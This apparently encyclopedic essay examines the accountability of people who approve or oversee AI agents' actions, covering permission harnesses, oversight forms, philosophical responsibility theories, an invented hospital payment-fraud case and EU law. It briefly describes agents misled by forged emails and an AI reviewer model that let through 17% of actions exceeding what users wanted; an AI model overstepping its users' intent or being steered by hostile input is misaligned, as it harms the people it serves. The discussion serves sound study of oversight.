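# Accountability of people who approve or oversee the actions of AI agents

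## What does it mean to oversee an AI agent, and to be accountable for it?

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that does a task in several steps, using tools such as email, a payment system or a command line. An agent can send a wrong message or payment itself, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer has no effect until a person acts on it. Organisations therefore assign people to watch, approve, correct or stop what agents do. These people are overseers, and an approver is an overseer whose consent the agent needs before it takes a particular action. Their accountability is a problem for moral philosophy, law and the study of organisations. It concerns what approvers must answer for when an action they approved does harm, and whether it matters that they had doubts at the time.

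How much an agent can do depends only partly on its model. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) describes an agent system as S = (M, H, E, U), where M is the model, H is the "harness" (the software around the model that holds its instructions, tools, credentials and approval steps), E is the environment in which actions have their effects, and U is the user or institution that delegates the authority. The same model can be harmless in one product and able to empty a bank account in another. Whether a person can approve or refuse an action before the agent takes it depends on how somebody configured the harness.

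### From an instruction to an executed payment

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent for purchasing, and an employee tells it to deal with the week's supplier invoices. The agent's model writes a plan to read the invoice inbox, match each invoice to an order, update the supplier records and pay what is due. It then works through the plan one step at a time, writing each step as a tool call, which is a structured request that names an operation and its details, such as "pay" with an account number and an amount. At this stage the request is only text, and no payment has been made.

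The harness checks the call against its rules before running it. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, has deny rules that block a tool, ask rules that prompt the user for approval, and allow rules that let the call through. The harness applies them in that order and stops at the first match, so a deny rule always overrides an allow rule. Anthropic notes that the harness enforces these rules, not the model. An instruction to the model changes what the agent tries to do but not what the harness permits.

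If a rule requires a person to review an action, the agent waits. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) calls this a review episode, in which the software pauses the action, shows the reviewer some context, records the decision and resumes according to the answer. The request on the screen is the approval prompt. If the reviewer approves, the harness sends the call to the payment system. This is execution, the moment the action takes effect. The model then receives the result and goes on to its next step. The order matters because, as Zhu and Cai point out, an agent that asks only after taking an irreversible step has notified the person but given them no control.

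A prompt can also tell the approver too little, even if it arrives in time. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) compares a bare "allow this action?" to the "confused deputy", an old problem in computer security in which an outsider tricks a program into using its legitimate authority on the outsider's behalf. A person who cannot see what authority their approval gives is in much the same position. If a new account number came from a fraudster's email, the approver's click lets the fraudster use the hospital's authority to make payments.

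### Forms of oversight

People can oversee an AI agent in several ways, which differ in what they let a person find out and prevent. The most familiar is approving single actions.

| Form | What the overseer can know | What the overseer can stop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approving each action | The step on the screen, with whatever context the prompt supplies | That step, before it takes effect |
| Approving a plan | The intended sequence, before most of its details exist | The whole approach, but no wrong detail that turns up later |
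| Writing standing permission rules | Kinds of action that one can foresee; nothing about the particular case | Every action that matches a rule, with nobody watching |
| Monitoring with the power to interrupt | The stream of steps as they happen | Steps that have not yet run, if the overseer notices in time |
| Reviewing afterwards | The finished result and the log | Nothing already executed; the reviewer can undo what is reversible and change later runs |

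The choice between approving plans and approving actions is partly a choice about how much detail the approver sees. Zhu and Cai write that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a mistake in the details of a later call, while an operator who sees every call may miss the one that matters among hundreds. For example, a user could reasonably approve the plan "Bring the supplier records up to date and pay what is due" and miss the fraud, because nobody had seen the fraudulent account number when the agent drew up the plan. Approving a plan can also remove later chances to object. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, one option for approving a plan in Claude Code also switches the session into a mode without routine prompts.

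In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) make the philosophical case for setting rules in advance. Their example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. If she approves every reply, she has delegated very little. If she only reviews patterns afterwards, she may discover that the agent has spent weeks declining meetings with a student she was supposed to supervise. They argue that she should therefore write down beforehand the agent's purposes, its limits, the considerations it should weigh and the conditions under which it must come back to her, then revise these rules in response to what the agent does. They see such rules as an addition to approval prompts, since the rules determine when a prompt appears.

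Standing rules fix what an agent may do, but this can be much broader than what the user meant. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, concludes that permission tools should distinguish between the two. It also recommends letting users refuse one action without ruling out a whole approach, and vice versa.

In some products, a second AI model now approves actions in place of a person. This is the default for interactive sessions in current versions of Claude Code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the reason as approval fatigue, the decline in attention that follows many approval prompts (users were accepting 93% of them). The reviewing model calls in a person only after it has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session. It let through 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic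 examined, the model had detected the danger but misjudged whether the user's earlier words covered the action. The sample is small, but the same difficulty applies to human approvals, because people can disagree afterwards about what an approval covered.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who use coding agents and found that they rarely monitored the agents as they worked, although monitoring seems to offer both detail and control. They glanced at the logs or took an unusually long run as a sign of trouble. Some said that an agent they corrected halfway did not get back on track, so they stopped it and started again. They put far more effort into planning beforehand and reviewing afterwards. Reviewing was also difficult, because code written by someone else is slow to understand and has to be read again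 after every fix. Several developers treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had then done.

Twelve of the 17 people worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and all 17 worked on software, where people can often undo a bad change. Someone who reviewed bank transfers with the same habits might discover a fraud only after the money was gone.

The usual advice in 2026 is to combine forms of oversight by putting human decisions at set points, matching them to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action, and relaxing them only as the agent proves reliable. *Authorization Architectures* would allow low-risk reading if it is logged, have software check medium-risk actions, and require fresh approval from the owner for external messages, permission changes, payments, deletions and deployments. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI asks organisations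 to require human approval at significant checkpoints, including high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and any boundary the user has set. The government launched the framework in January (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). The law firm Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that a May update added practices on automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

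A change to a supplier's bank details, followed by a large payment, would require a human decision under either scheme. Neither scheme can determine whether the person making it has the time, information and authority to refuse.

### Who is involved

A programmer working alone with an agent fills most of the roles herself. She gives the instruction, sees the approval prompt, knows what she meant and lives with the result. In a hospital, different people and organisations hold these roles. An assigned reviewer gets prompts about tasks that someone else started, sometimes with little other information. The manager who set up the workflow decided which actions need approval, who gives it and how much time they have. The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use, and it gave the agent access to its accounts. The provider built the system. Other people delegated nothing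 but still bear the effects, such as a supplier whose payment goes to somebody else.

Opinions differ on how to divide accountability. ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?* quotes Donna Wilczek of Basware, an invoicing-software company, who holds that accountability follows ownership of the process and that an employee reviewing one exception answers for the decision they are actually able to make. Daria Hvizdalova of the automation company Make wants a named person behind every important workflow, with the authority to change or suspend it. Such a person is close to a decision owner, meaning someone who has authority over a decision and can be asked later to explain it. Jerry Caviston, who runs the software company Archive360, holds the organisation that deploys the agent accountable. In his view, a business that let the agent into its own systems cannot simply blame the supplier for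 the damage, even if a defect makes the supplier partly responsible. All three work for vendors, and Caviston's view favours vendors, though it may still be right.

Baum and colleagues assign duties to more parties. The deployer must provide a competent overseer, the provider must supply a system that a person can actually oversee, and whoever sets the agent's rules must set rules adequate to that role. They hold that when a harm falls within the duties of two parties, each must answer for it in full, and they reject the idea that more responsibility for one party leaves less for the rest. If that is right, neither the reviewer who approved a harmful action nor the manager who designed the bad workflow is excused merely by the other's part in it.

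### Responsibility, liability, answerability and accountability

People use "responsible" to mean several things. A person is morally responsible for an action or its results when it is fitting to praise or blame them for it. Liability means being legally bound to pay for harm or for breaking a rule, or to face punishment or discipline for it. Answerability is the duty to explain and justify one's conduct to someone entitled to ask. Accountability is answerability plus the possibility of consequences.

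Blame and liability do not always go together. A hospital may have to bear a loss although nobody in it did anything blameworthy, and a manager who pressures a subordinate may deserve blame without owing anyone money. Baum and colleagues treat answerability as coming before blame. The person first owes an answer, and blame depends on how good that answer is. The answer may be a justification, which denies that the conduct was a fault, or an excuse, which admits the fault but denies that blame is fair, for instance because the person could not reasonably have known. They treat who must pay compensation as a separate question.

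The fuller account of accountability used here comes from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), which the public administration scholar Mark Bovens wrote with the European Union in mind. He describes accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a superior, a court, an audit office, a parliament or a journalist. The actor has to explain and justify his or her conduct, and the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, usually in that order. The actor may then face consequences.

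Scholars disagree about whether the last clause, about consequences, belongs in the definition. Some think that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens keeps the clause, arguing that without it the actor is only supplying information, but he avoids the word "sanctions". An ombudsman with no power to punish can still get a wrong put right, and bad publicity can wreck a career without any formal penalty. The definition requires only that consequences be possible, even if nobody imposes them.

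On this definition, openness alone does not make anyone accountable, because it does not guarantee that a particular forum will examine what is disclosed. An agent system could keep a perfect log of every prompt and click, but if nobody were entitled to question the people named in it, none of them would be accountable in Bovens's sense. *Accountability Capture* (2025) applies his model to record-keeping for algorithmic systems and treats records as supporting accountability when they help an actor give an account to a forum. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* observes that accountability generally takes place after the event, even where a forum monitors conduct as it happens. So a note that an approver writes before execution may be most useful months later, when people who were not there review the decision.

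### An invented example: Mara and the 180,000 euros

Mara is the assigned reviewer at the invented hospital. The purchasing agent proposes to change a supplier's bank details and to pay that supplier 180,000 euros, and a single approval prompt covers both. Mara has doubts about the request, but her manager wants the supplier paid today. She clicks approve, the harness executes both steps, and the request proves fraudulent. Afterwards Mara says she had been against it.

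Mara saw the action before it ran and could have stopped it with a button, so she had more control than somebody who reviews payments at the end of the month. But she did not choose to put a change of bank details and a large payment behind the same button. ITPro's article suggests that a change of bank details might need a separate verification process, outside the agent's control. The log records her name, the time and her approval, but not whether she was reluctant or confident. Several forums might now question her, including the hospital's auditors, perhaps a court, and her own manager, who was also involved in what happened.

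Mara's case raises three questions. What is she accountable for, given that she approved the step under pressure but could have refused? What should she have written down before approving it? And how much should someone investigating what happened rely on her later statement, since she would have reason to make it whether or not it was true?

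## When is an approver morally responsible for what the agent does?

Before blaming someone for an outcome, philosophers usually ask whether the person had control over it and knew what they were doing. The political theorist Dennis Thompson's *Designing Responsibility* (2017) states these conditions in a form that suits organisations. Someone is responsible for an outcome insofar as their act or omission was a cause of it and they acted neither in ignorance nor under compulsion. Causation is only a threshold condition, but ignorance and compulsion come in degrees, so they also affect how responsible the person is.

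An approver may be able to refuse an action without being able to see what it will do. For example, her approval prompt might show only the name of a script and two buttons. She has some control, since the script will not run unless she allows it. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, call this arrangement "trivial monitoring" because the person can halt the machine but cannot otherwise change its output. Their example is a route planner that offers a driver one route to accept or reject. The driver would have more influence if she chose among several routes or worked out the journey with the planner step by step. They still consider the power to halt a crucial safety role. That power satisfies the control condition if halting would have prevented the harm.

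Whether the approver knew enough to be responsible is harder to settle. Thompson accepts ignorance as an excuse only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. A person need not have foreseen the particular mistake if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. The approver in this example also knows that she cannot see what the script does. Like a nurse holding an unlabelled syringe, she cannot use her ignorance as an excuse, because it was a reason not to proceed. She is therefore responsible for authorising an action she could not judge, which is less serious than knowingly authorising a harmful one. She is even less blameworthy if all her prompts are equally opaque and refusing them all would mean not doing her job.

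People's sense of responsibility seems to depend on both conditions. In an experiment on human oversight that involved a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash, than participants who had one. This is evidence about how people feel, and they can feel blameless even when they are to blame.

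### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the programmer and philosopher Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued that for some actions of machines nobody meets these conditions. His argument has a moral premise, four premises about technology and one about what society will accept:

1. It is just to hold someone responsible for a machine's action only if they had enough control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose among alternatives.
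2. Programmers are losing this control. Someone who writes every line of a program can inspect and correct it, but someone who trains a neural network can only infer what it has learned by testing it.
3. The place where a machine operates increasingly shapes its behaviour, and its makers cannot predict that influence.
4. To be useful in changing conditions, machines must learn while they work, so they will also make mistakes while they work.
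5. A human supervisor often cannot make up for this, either because the machine has better information or because it acts too fast on too many variables.
6. Society will not give such machines up, because simpler ones cannot do the same tasks.

Matthias concludes that for a growing class of actions, nobody has enough control to be justly held responsible. In one of his examples, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since the sale. If a technician loses a Mars vehicle in a hole while steering it through a sandstorm with a 20-minute radio delay, society bears the cost. Matthias accepts that some accidents like this have no culprit, but he worries that they are becoming common.

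In a footnote about a machine that diagnoses lung cancer, Matthias considers using an approver to close the gap. He rejects the idea because the machine is meant for places that have no expert to check it, and if every machine could have an expert, nobody would need the machine. Organisations do now have people approve what AI agents do, but this is practical because the approver does not redo the agent's work. If she sees one line of a task for which the agent has read 300 emails, she fits the fifth premise exactly. The organisation can then name her as the person responsible, even though nobody may be in control of the agent.

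The fourth premise fits some agents only loosely, since a model's internal settings may stay fixed after training. Even then, the emails and files it reads still affect what it does. I give more weight to a problem with the first premise, which leaves open how precisely a person must be able to predict an action. A hospital can predict that its agent will sometimes accept a forged invoice without knowing which invoice it will get wrong.

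By Thompson's standard, that general knowledge is enough. Matthias allows that a manufacturer who hid the dangers of its lifts would be at fault, but he treats this as separate from responsibility for the half-hour wait. So they disagree about whether someone who knowingly runs a risk is responsible for the harm that results. People ordinarily think so, and they hold a speeding driver responsible for a crash even though he could not have said where it would happen. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* likewise denies that AI systems necessarily create a responsibility gap. Matthias later gave a more political answer, telling The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

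### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, reply that people can remain responsible for what autonomous systems do if the systems and the institutions around them meet certain requirements. Writing mainly about weapons, they argue that having a person "in the loop" is not enough for control, because that person may only be pressing a button by reflex when a light comes on. They also argue that control does not require a person close to the action. They propose two necessary conditions for control, which they call tracking and tracing.

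A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. The condition adapts the philosopher Robert Nozick's account of knowledge, in which knowing something depends partly on what a person would believe if the facts were different. One example of failure is an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but had learned to detect snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

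The purchasing agent at Mara's hospital may have the same flaw. The reason to pay is that the hospital owes the supplier money, so the payment should depend on whether the new account belongs to the supplier. Tracking requires that the payment would go through if the account were the supplier's and would not if it were someone else's. An agent that accepts whatever account is in the latest email meets only the first condition. On this theory the human operators are part of the system, so a reviewer can help it meet the second, but only if she would stop a payment to the wrong account.

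Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system can understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them accountable for what it does. The idea comes from cases like that of a drunk driver, who could not drive safely when he crashed but is responsible because he chose to drink knowing he would drive.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how a responsibility gap can persist when no single person both understands a system's limits and accepts responsibility for its use. A weapon's programmers may know its limits but assume that commanders are responsible, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. In the hospital, the provider's engineers might know that forged emails easily fool the agent, while Mara knows only that her name is on the approval. The reply therefore gives a condition for closing the gap, but doesn't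 show that any particular organisation has met it. It also leaves much of Mara's responsibility unsettled, because tracing requires only one suitable person in the chain, and that person could be the manager who set up the workflow.

### Four conditions for effective oversight, applied to Mara

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) call oversight effective if and only if the overseer has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. They equate the first three with moral responsibility. All four conditions come in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the setting.

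Causal power is the ability to establish a sufficient causal connection to the relevant part of the world. An overseer lacks it if the stop button is broken or the workplace ignores what they do. Sterz and colleagues call the options in such cases "pseudo-options", and distinguish them from options that are real but unattractive. Mara's option to refuse was unattractive but real, because her button worked and refusing would have stopped both the change of bank details and the payment. Her power would be more doubtful if her manager routinely sent refused payments to a colleague who approved everything.

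Epistemic access means that overseers have "sufficient knowledge of their decision situation". They should understand what the system is doing, what the risks are and what their possible interventions would do, but they need not know everything. Mara knew that a large payment would follow a change of bank details, and she had doubts. If she also knew that fraudsters commonly ask for such changes, she knew enough to pause and telephone the supplier. A prompt that showed only the supplier's name and a total would have given her much less information.

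Sterz and colleagues define self-control as the ability to choose any of the available courses of action and follow through. Their examples of people who lack it include someone severely short of sleep and someone whose job is so dull that a normal person's mind would wander. Mara was alert enough to be worried. Her manager's impatience made refusing unpleasant, but nothing in the story suggests she couldn't refuse.

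Fitting intentions are the weakest point. An overseer should intend to reduce risk while giving due weight to other people's interests. Sterz and colleagues warn of role conflicts, as when a personnel manager must both recruit the best candidates and correct unfairness in the software that ranks them. Mara had to guard the hospital's money and also get a supplier paid by the evening, and she put the deadline first. Sterz and colleagues add that having to explain her decisions can make an overseer more careful, but can also discourage her from overriding the system if only overriding requires a report.

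On the facts given, Mara was probably responsible for the approval even though her oversight was ineffective. Read literally, however, the definition implies that someone who approves without reading is not responsible, because she lacks knowledge of the situation. Sterz and colleagues presumably do not intend that. The remedy is to ask whether the approver was in a position to know, as under the tracing condition, or to reject negligent ignorance as an excuse, as Thompson does.

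### The problem of many hands

Mara was not the only one who helped bring about the payment. The "problem of many hands" is Thompson's name for the difficulty of identifying who is responsible when many people contribute to an organisation's decisions. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), he argues that the usual solutions distort the idea of responsibility. One is to blame whoever is at the top. Another is to blame the organisation as a whole, which makes everyone equally guilty or excuses everyone.

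He proposes instead to describe more exactly what each person is responsible for. Perhaps nobody is responsible for all the environmental damage from an oil spill, but particular people failed to take the usual precautions when drilling the well. In the hospital, somebody put two risky steps behind one button, somebody let the agent take bank details from emails, the manager demanded speed, and Mara approved. The philosophers Braham and van Hees call this fragmented responsibility, where different people are responsible for different features of an outcome. They distinguish it from a responsibility void, where nobody is responsible for the outcome at all.

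Thompson also rejects the excuse that somebody else would have done the same. If it excused Mara, it would also excuse every colleague who might have taken her place, and nobody would be responsible. He therefore sets aside any other act that would have been enough to produce the outcome, and counts an act as a cause if the outcome would not then have happened without it.

Baum and colleagues would deny that these four contributors each carry about a quarter of the responsibility. Parfit (1984), in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, rejects a similar "share-of-the-total" view for benefits and harms. Suppose one approval is enough to release a payment and two reviewers happen to click at the same moment. Each did what she would have done alone, with the same knowledge and the same power to release the money, so it is hard to see how the other's click could halve her responsibility.

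The argument is less straightforward if the payment needs both signatures, because each reviewer then supplies only part of the cause. *Who Is Responsible* sets out a radical answer, using the example of two people who kill someone together. Each can treat the other's contribution as background, like the mechanism of a gun, and each is then as responsible as a lone killer. This is more convincing for conspirators, who both intend the death, than for two reviewers. The reviewers' difficulty is instead that either could have stopped the payment alone, which is the purpose of requiring two signatures.

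Compensation is different because people can divide it, and their shares of a 180,000 euro loss have to add up to 180,000 euros. Thompson concedes that an organisation may do far more harm than its members' individual faults would seem to explain.

### Four ways to answer the prompt

Suppose first that Mara approves the payment without reading the prompt. She could have stopped the payment, and her ignorance is her own fault, so it does not excuse her. How responsible she is for the fraud depends on what she would have seen. If the prompt showed an account in an unfamiliar country, she let the fraud through by being careless. If a careful reader would have noticed nothing, she was just as careless, but reading the prompt would not have prevented the loss.

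If Mara looks, has doubts and approves anyway, she has been more conscientious but has less of an excuse, because she was aware of the risk. Approving despite doubts can be justified, since a reviewer who waited for certainty would never pay anyone, and some deliveries are urgent. Whether it is depends on how the risk compares with the cost of checking. Suppose a phone call would expose any fraud but delay the payment by a day, which would cost 500 euros. If Mara thinks there is a one in a hundred chance of fraud, approving at once carries an expected loss of 1,800 euros. On these invented figures, she should call whenever she puts the chance above about 0.3%, so even a vague unease might be enough reason to call.

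In a third version, Mara tells her manager about her doubts, he orders her to approve, and she does. She may say that she had no choice. Thompson takes officials who say this to mean that they did not choose the range of options, like Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw his cargo overboard or lose the ship. They remain responsible for choosing among the options they realistically had. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven recall a harsher example, in which a captain tells Jim to pick one prisoner for execution or all the prisoners will die. The philosopher Frances Kamm holds the captain responsible for the threat. Mara's manager also created her dilemma, but her refusal would have delayed a payment, while Jim's would have led to more deaths. If the manager had threatened to dismiss her, she would have a better excuse, though still not as good as Jim's.

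Her objection makes the manager more responsible, because he can no longer say that he did not know, but it does not make her any less responsible.

In the final case, Mara refuses to approve the payment. If the manager then gets a colleague to approve, Mara is not a cause of it, although she may still owe the colleague a warning. Refusing can also be blameworthy. If the request had been genuine and she had refused it out of laziness while a ward ran short of supplies, she would have been responsible for the shortage.

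### Does an objection reduce blame if the objector still consents?

The case for blaming Mara is that the agent needed her approval and she gave it. The software sent the same payment to the same account as it would have if she had approved without objecting. Her objection also shows that she recognised the danger, so she cannot plead ignorance. And if objecting and then approving were enough to escape blame, every approver could do it, and a safeguard that depends on people withholding consent would never stop anything. Thompson argues similarly against the excuse that somebody else would have done it, because an excuse available to everyone leaves nobody responsible.

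But an approver's blame depends on more than the final click. By objecting before execution, Mara gave someone with more authority a reason and the time to stop, which silent doubt could not have done. Wikisum's *Thompson*, a set of student notes on the 1980 article, reports as one of his complaints that collective responsibility cannot distinguish people who protested from people who did not, although we usually think the protesters less responsible. Deferring can also be reasonable, since a good reviewer sometimes changes her mind. If the manager answers that he has just spoken to the supplier, Mara has new evidence from somebody who may know more than she does.

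Each argument is right about a different thing. Mara consented despite her objection, so she remains responsible for the approval, but the objection can reduce how much blame she deserves. It should reduce it considerably if it was specific, reached someone who could stop the payment and received an answer she had reason to believe, or if refusing would have had serious consequences for her. It should reduce it only a little if she could easily have refused and the answer was only "do it anyway", because she then knew about the danger and chose not to prevent it when she could have. Whether an institution should release such a person from legal liability is a separate question.

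Following an order does not settle the matter either. In *Ruthlessness in Public Life*, Thomas Nagel observes that office-holders seem insulated from what they do in their roles, and he finds this puzzling. Some people stay in a bad role to keep out someone worse. According to the Wikisum notes, Thompson's discussion includes the Nazi officer Kurt Gerstein as an example. This justification would help Mara only if her staying made harmful payments less likely.

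### Impossible reviewing jobs

Some reviewers have no good way to answer the approval prompts they receive. If Mara gets 400 prompts in an eight-hour shift, she has 72 seconds for each. If checking one properly takes five minutes, she can check only 96. She could refuse any single payment, but she cannot check them all properly, and whoever set her workload could have worked this out beforehand. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that badly designed oversight gives people responsibility without the agency to prevent harm, and so creates an illusion of human control. Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person in this position, who takes the blame for a system she barely controlled.

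Responsibility shifts back to the designers when they had the knowledge and authority to fix the job and did not. Mara is excused only for the payments she could not have checked, and only to the extent that she lacked knowledge or control. If she spent her shift chatting, the impossible workload does not excuse her for approving an obvious forgery she would have caught in ten seconds. A suitable standard for such cases, described in a review of Thompson's book *Restoring Responsibility*, is what an average official could have accomplished in the circumstances.

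The designer can also be hard to identify. Thompson notes that the people who knew about a defect often lacked the power to correct it, while those with the power did not know about it, though they usually should have known. He recommends naming people in advance to monitor an organisation's structure and change it where necessary, and keeping them well informed and free from undue pressure. A hospital that did this could ask a specific person why its reviewers had 72 seconds.

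Accepting an impossible job can itself be blameworthy. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use the example of a pilot whose aircraft has an automatic collision-avoidance system. Before the flight, he should check whether the cockpit will let him do what he ought to do, or have someone check for him. If he could have done this but did not, and the system later prevents him from avoiding a collision, he is responsible because of the missed check. But he has to rely on engineers and inspectors, and if they failed him, the responsibility may be theirs. Designers must not make the check impossible or unduly difficult.

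An approver's blame for accepting the job therefore depends on what she could have found out and what she would have lost by declining. A clerk whose employer adds agent approvals to her existing work, without telling her how many to expect, does nothing wrong by taking them on. A finance director who agrees to be the named approver for a bonus, and never asks how many payments that involves, is more like the drunk driver. After a month, though, the clerk knows that she cannot check most of what she approves, and she should tell someone who can change that. If nobody acts, she has a stronger excuse for the errors she misses, but not for telling the auditors that she checks every payment.

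## What does the law demand of the people who approve?

Most legal duties to oversee AI bind organisations. An employer may have to appoint, train and equip the person who approves an AI agent's actions. That person's own legal duties come mainly from older rules about carelessness and professional conduct. Mara, who approved a fraudulent payment of 180,000 euros at the invented hospital, would have broken none of the AI rules described below.

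### The EU AI Act

The European Union's 2024 AI Act applies its main oversight rules only to "high-risk" systems. These include systems meant for listed purposes in areas such as recruitment, education, credit and law enforcement, and AI used for safety in regulated products such as medical devices. Paying suppliers falls into neither category. But suppose the hospital also uses an agent to screen applications for nursing jobs, and a second reviewer, Jonas, approves the rejections before they go out. Screening job applicants is a listed purpose, so the rules would cover the system he oversees.

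The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires the provider to design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The assigned overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output and safely halt it. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify some for the deployer to put in place. The measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context.

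Article 14 gives Jonas abilities but no duties. He must be able to reject the agent's choice "in any particular situation", but the article does not specify when he should do so or require him to give reasons. These abilities roughly match knowledge and causal power, two of the conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues proposed. The article does not address pressure from a manager who wants all the rejections sent by the evening.

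Article 14 requires a second human check only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum, so some of the most likely users may be exempt.

*Article 26*, in the European Commission's text, requires the hospital, as deployer, to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". This is the closest the Act comes to regulating Jonas's working conditions. If he had 72 seconds for each application, he could argue that he lacked the necessary support, but the article does not define support and leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. The IAPP, an association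 of privacy professionals, has published a warning that an organisation chart is not enough to show compliance. The recommended evidence includes a named reviewer, that person's authority to decide, a trigger for intervening and a route for passing problems upwards. This is practical advice, since Article 26 lists no such documents.

Article 26 can also oblige a deployer to act on a reviewer's doubts. If the deployer has reason to think that the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. Suppose Jonas reports that the agent keeps rejecting qualified applicants with foreign names. His report may give the hospital such a reason, and it would then be legally risky for the hospital to keep using the agent. Article 26 places the duty to act on the hospital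 and does not require Jonas to report his doubts.

Under the European Commission's text of *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log is meant to help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. The article expressly requires the log to identify the people who verified a result in only one case, remote biometric identification, and even then it does not require the log to include their reasons.

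Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the provider must keep its technical documentation available for ten years after the system goes on the market. If a rejected nurse sued after eight months, the provider would still have the technical documentation, but the log of her rejection might be gone. The marked-up text also requires the provider to set out the responsibilities of its management and staff in an "accountability framework", but Article 26 does not require the hospital to have one.

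None of these duties on high-risk systems applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and adopted in July 2026, moved their start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed purposes such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. If sectoral law for those products already gives equal protection, the Commission may also limit Article 14, but not Article 26.

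A system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt unless its design changes significantly. The exemption also covers later copies of the same model. A private hospital could therefore buy a recruitment agent in 2029 and have no obligations under Article 26, if the supplier first sold it before December 2027 and had not significantly changed its design since. Agent software changes quickly, so the exemption may matter less than it seems. For systems intended for public authorities, Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives a final deadline of 2 August 2030.

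National authorities will supervise most deployers. The EU's AI Office has exclusive powers where one company or group makes both an AI system and the general-purpose model underneath it, but these powers cover only deployers in the same group. A hospital that bought its agent from another company would answer to a national authority. The Act's penalties apply to "operators", which include providers and deployers but not the employees they assign to oversight. For breaches of Article 26, the maximum fine is generally 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. However, a self-employed professional can be a deployer, and then has both the deployer's duties and the overseer's job.

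One provision, Article 4, already covers Mara's purchasing agent because it applies to AI systems whether or not they are high-risk. It requires deployers to support the "AI literacy" of staff who use these systems. The Omnibus softened this duty, so the hospital need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) notes that deployers of high-risk systems must still meet the stricter competence and training requirements of Article 26. Under Article 4, the hospital owes Mara some help understanding the agent, but the Act gives her no right to more time or to a manager who accepts refusals.

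### When human involvement counts under data protection law

The AI Act requires human oversight of certain systems. Data protection law restricts decisions made without real human involvement, so regulators and courts have had to work out what counts as real involvement.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, if the law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

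The EU's data protection authorities explained in 2018 guidelines that a token gesture does not count as human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If Jonas approves every rejection without opening the applications, the decisions still count as solely automated, and the hospital needs one of the three legal grounds, just as it would without him. In the moral analysis, an approver who does not read what he approves is still responsible for approving it. The two results are compatible because Article 22 protects the applicant and does not judge Jonas.

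The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates scores predicting whether people will repay their debts. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her score, and she asked SCHUFA for more information about the score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general description of its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that the bank made the decision and that SCHUFA only did preparatory work.

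The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The court relied on the German court's finding that the bank almost always refused a loan when the score was low. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, there would be a gap in people's protection, because the scoring company would not count as taking a decision and the bank that took it would not have the information to explain the score.

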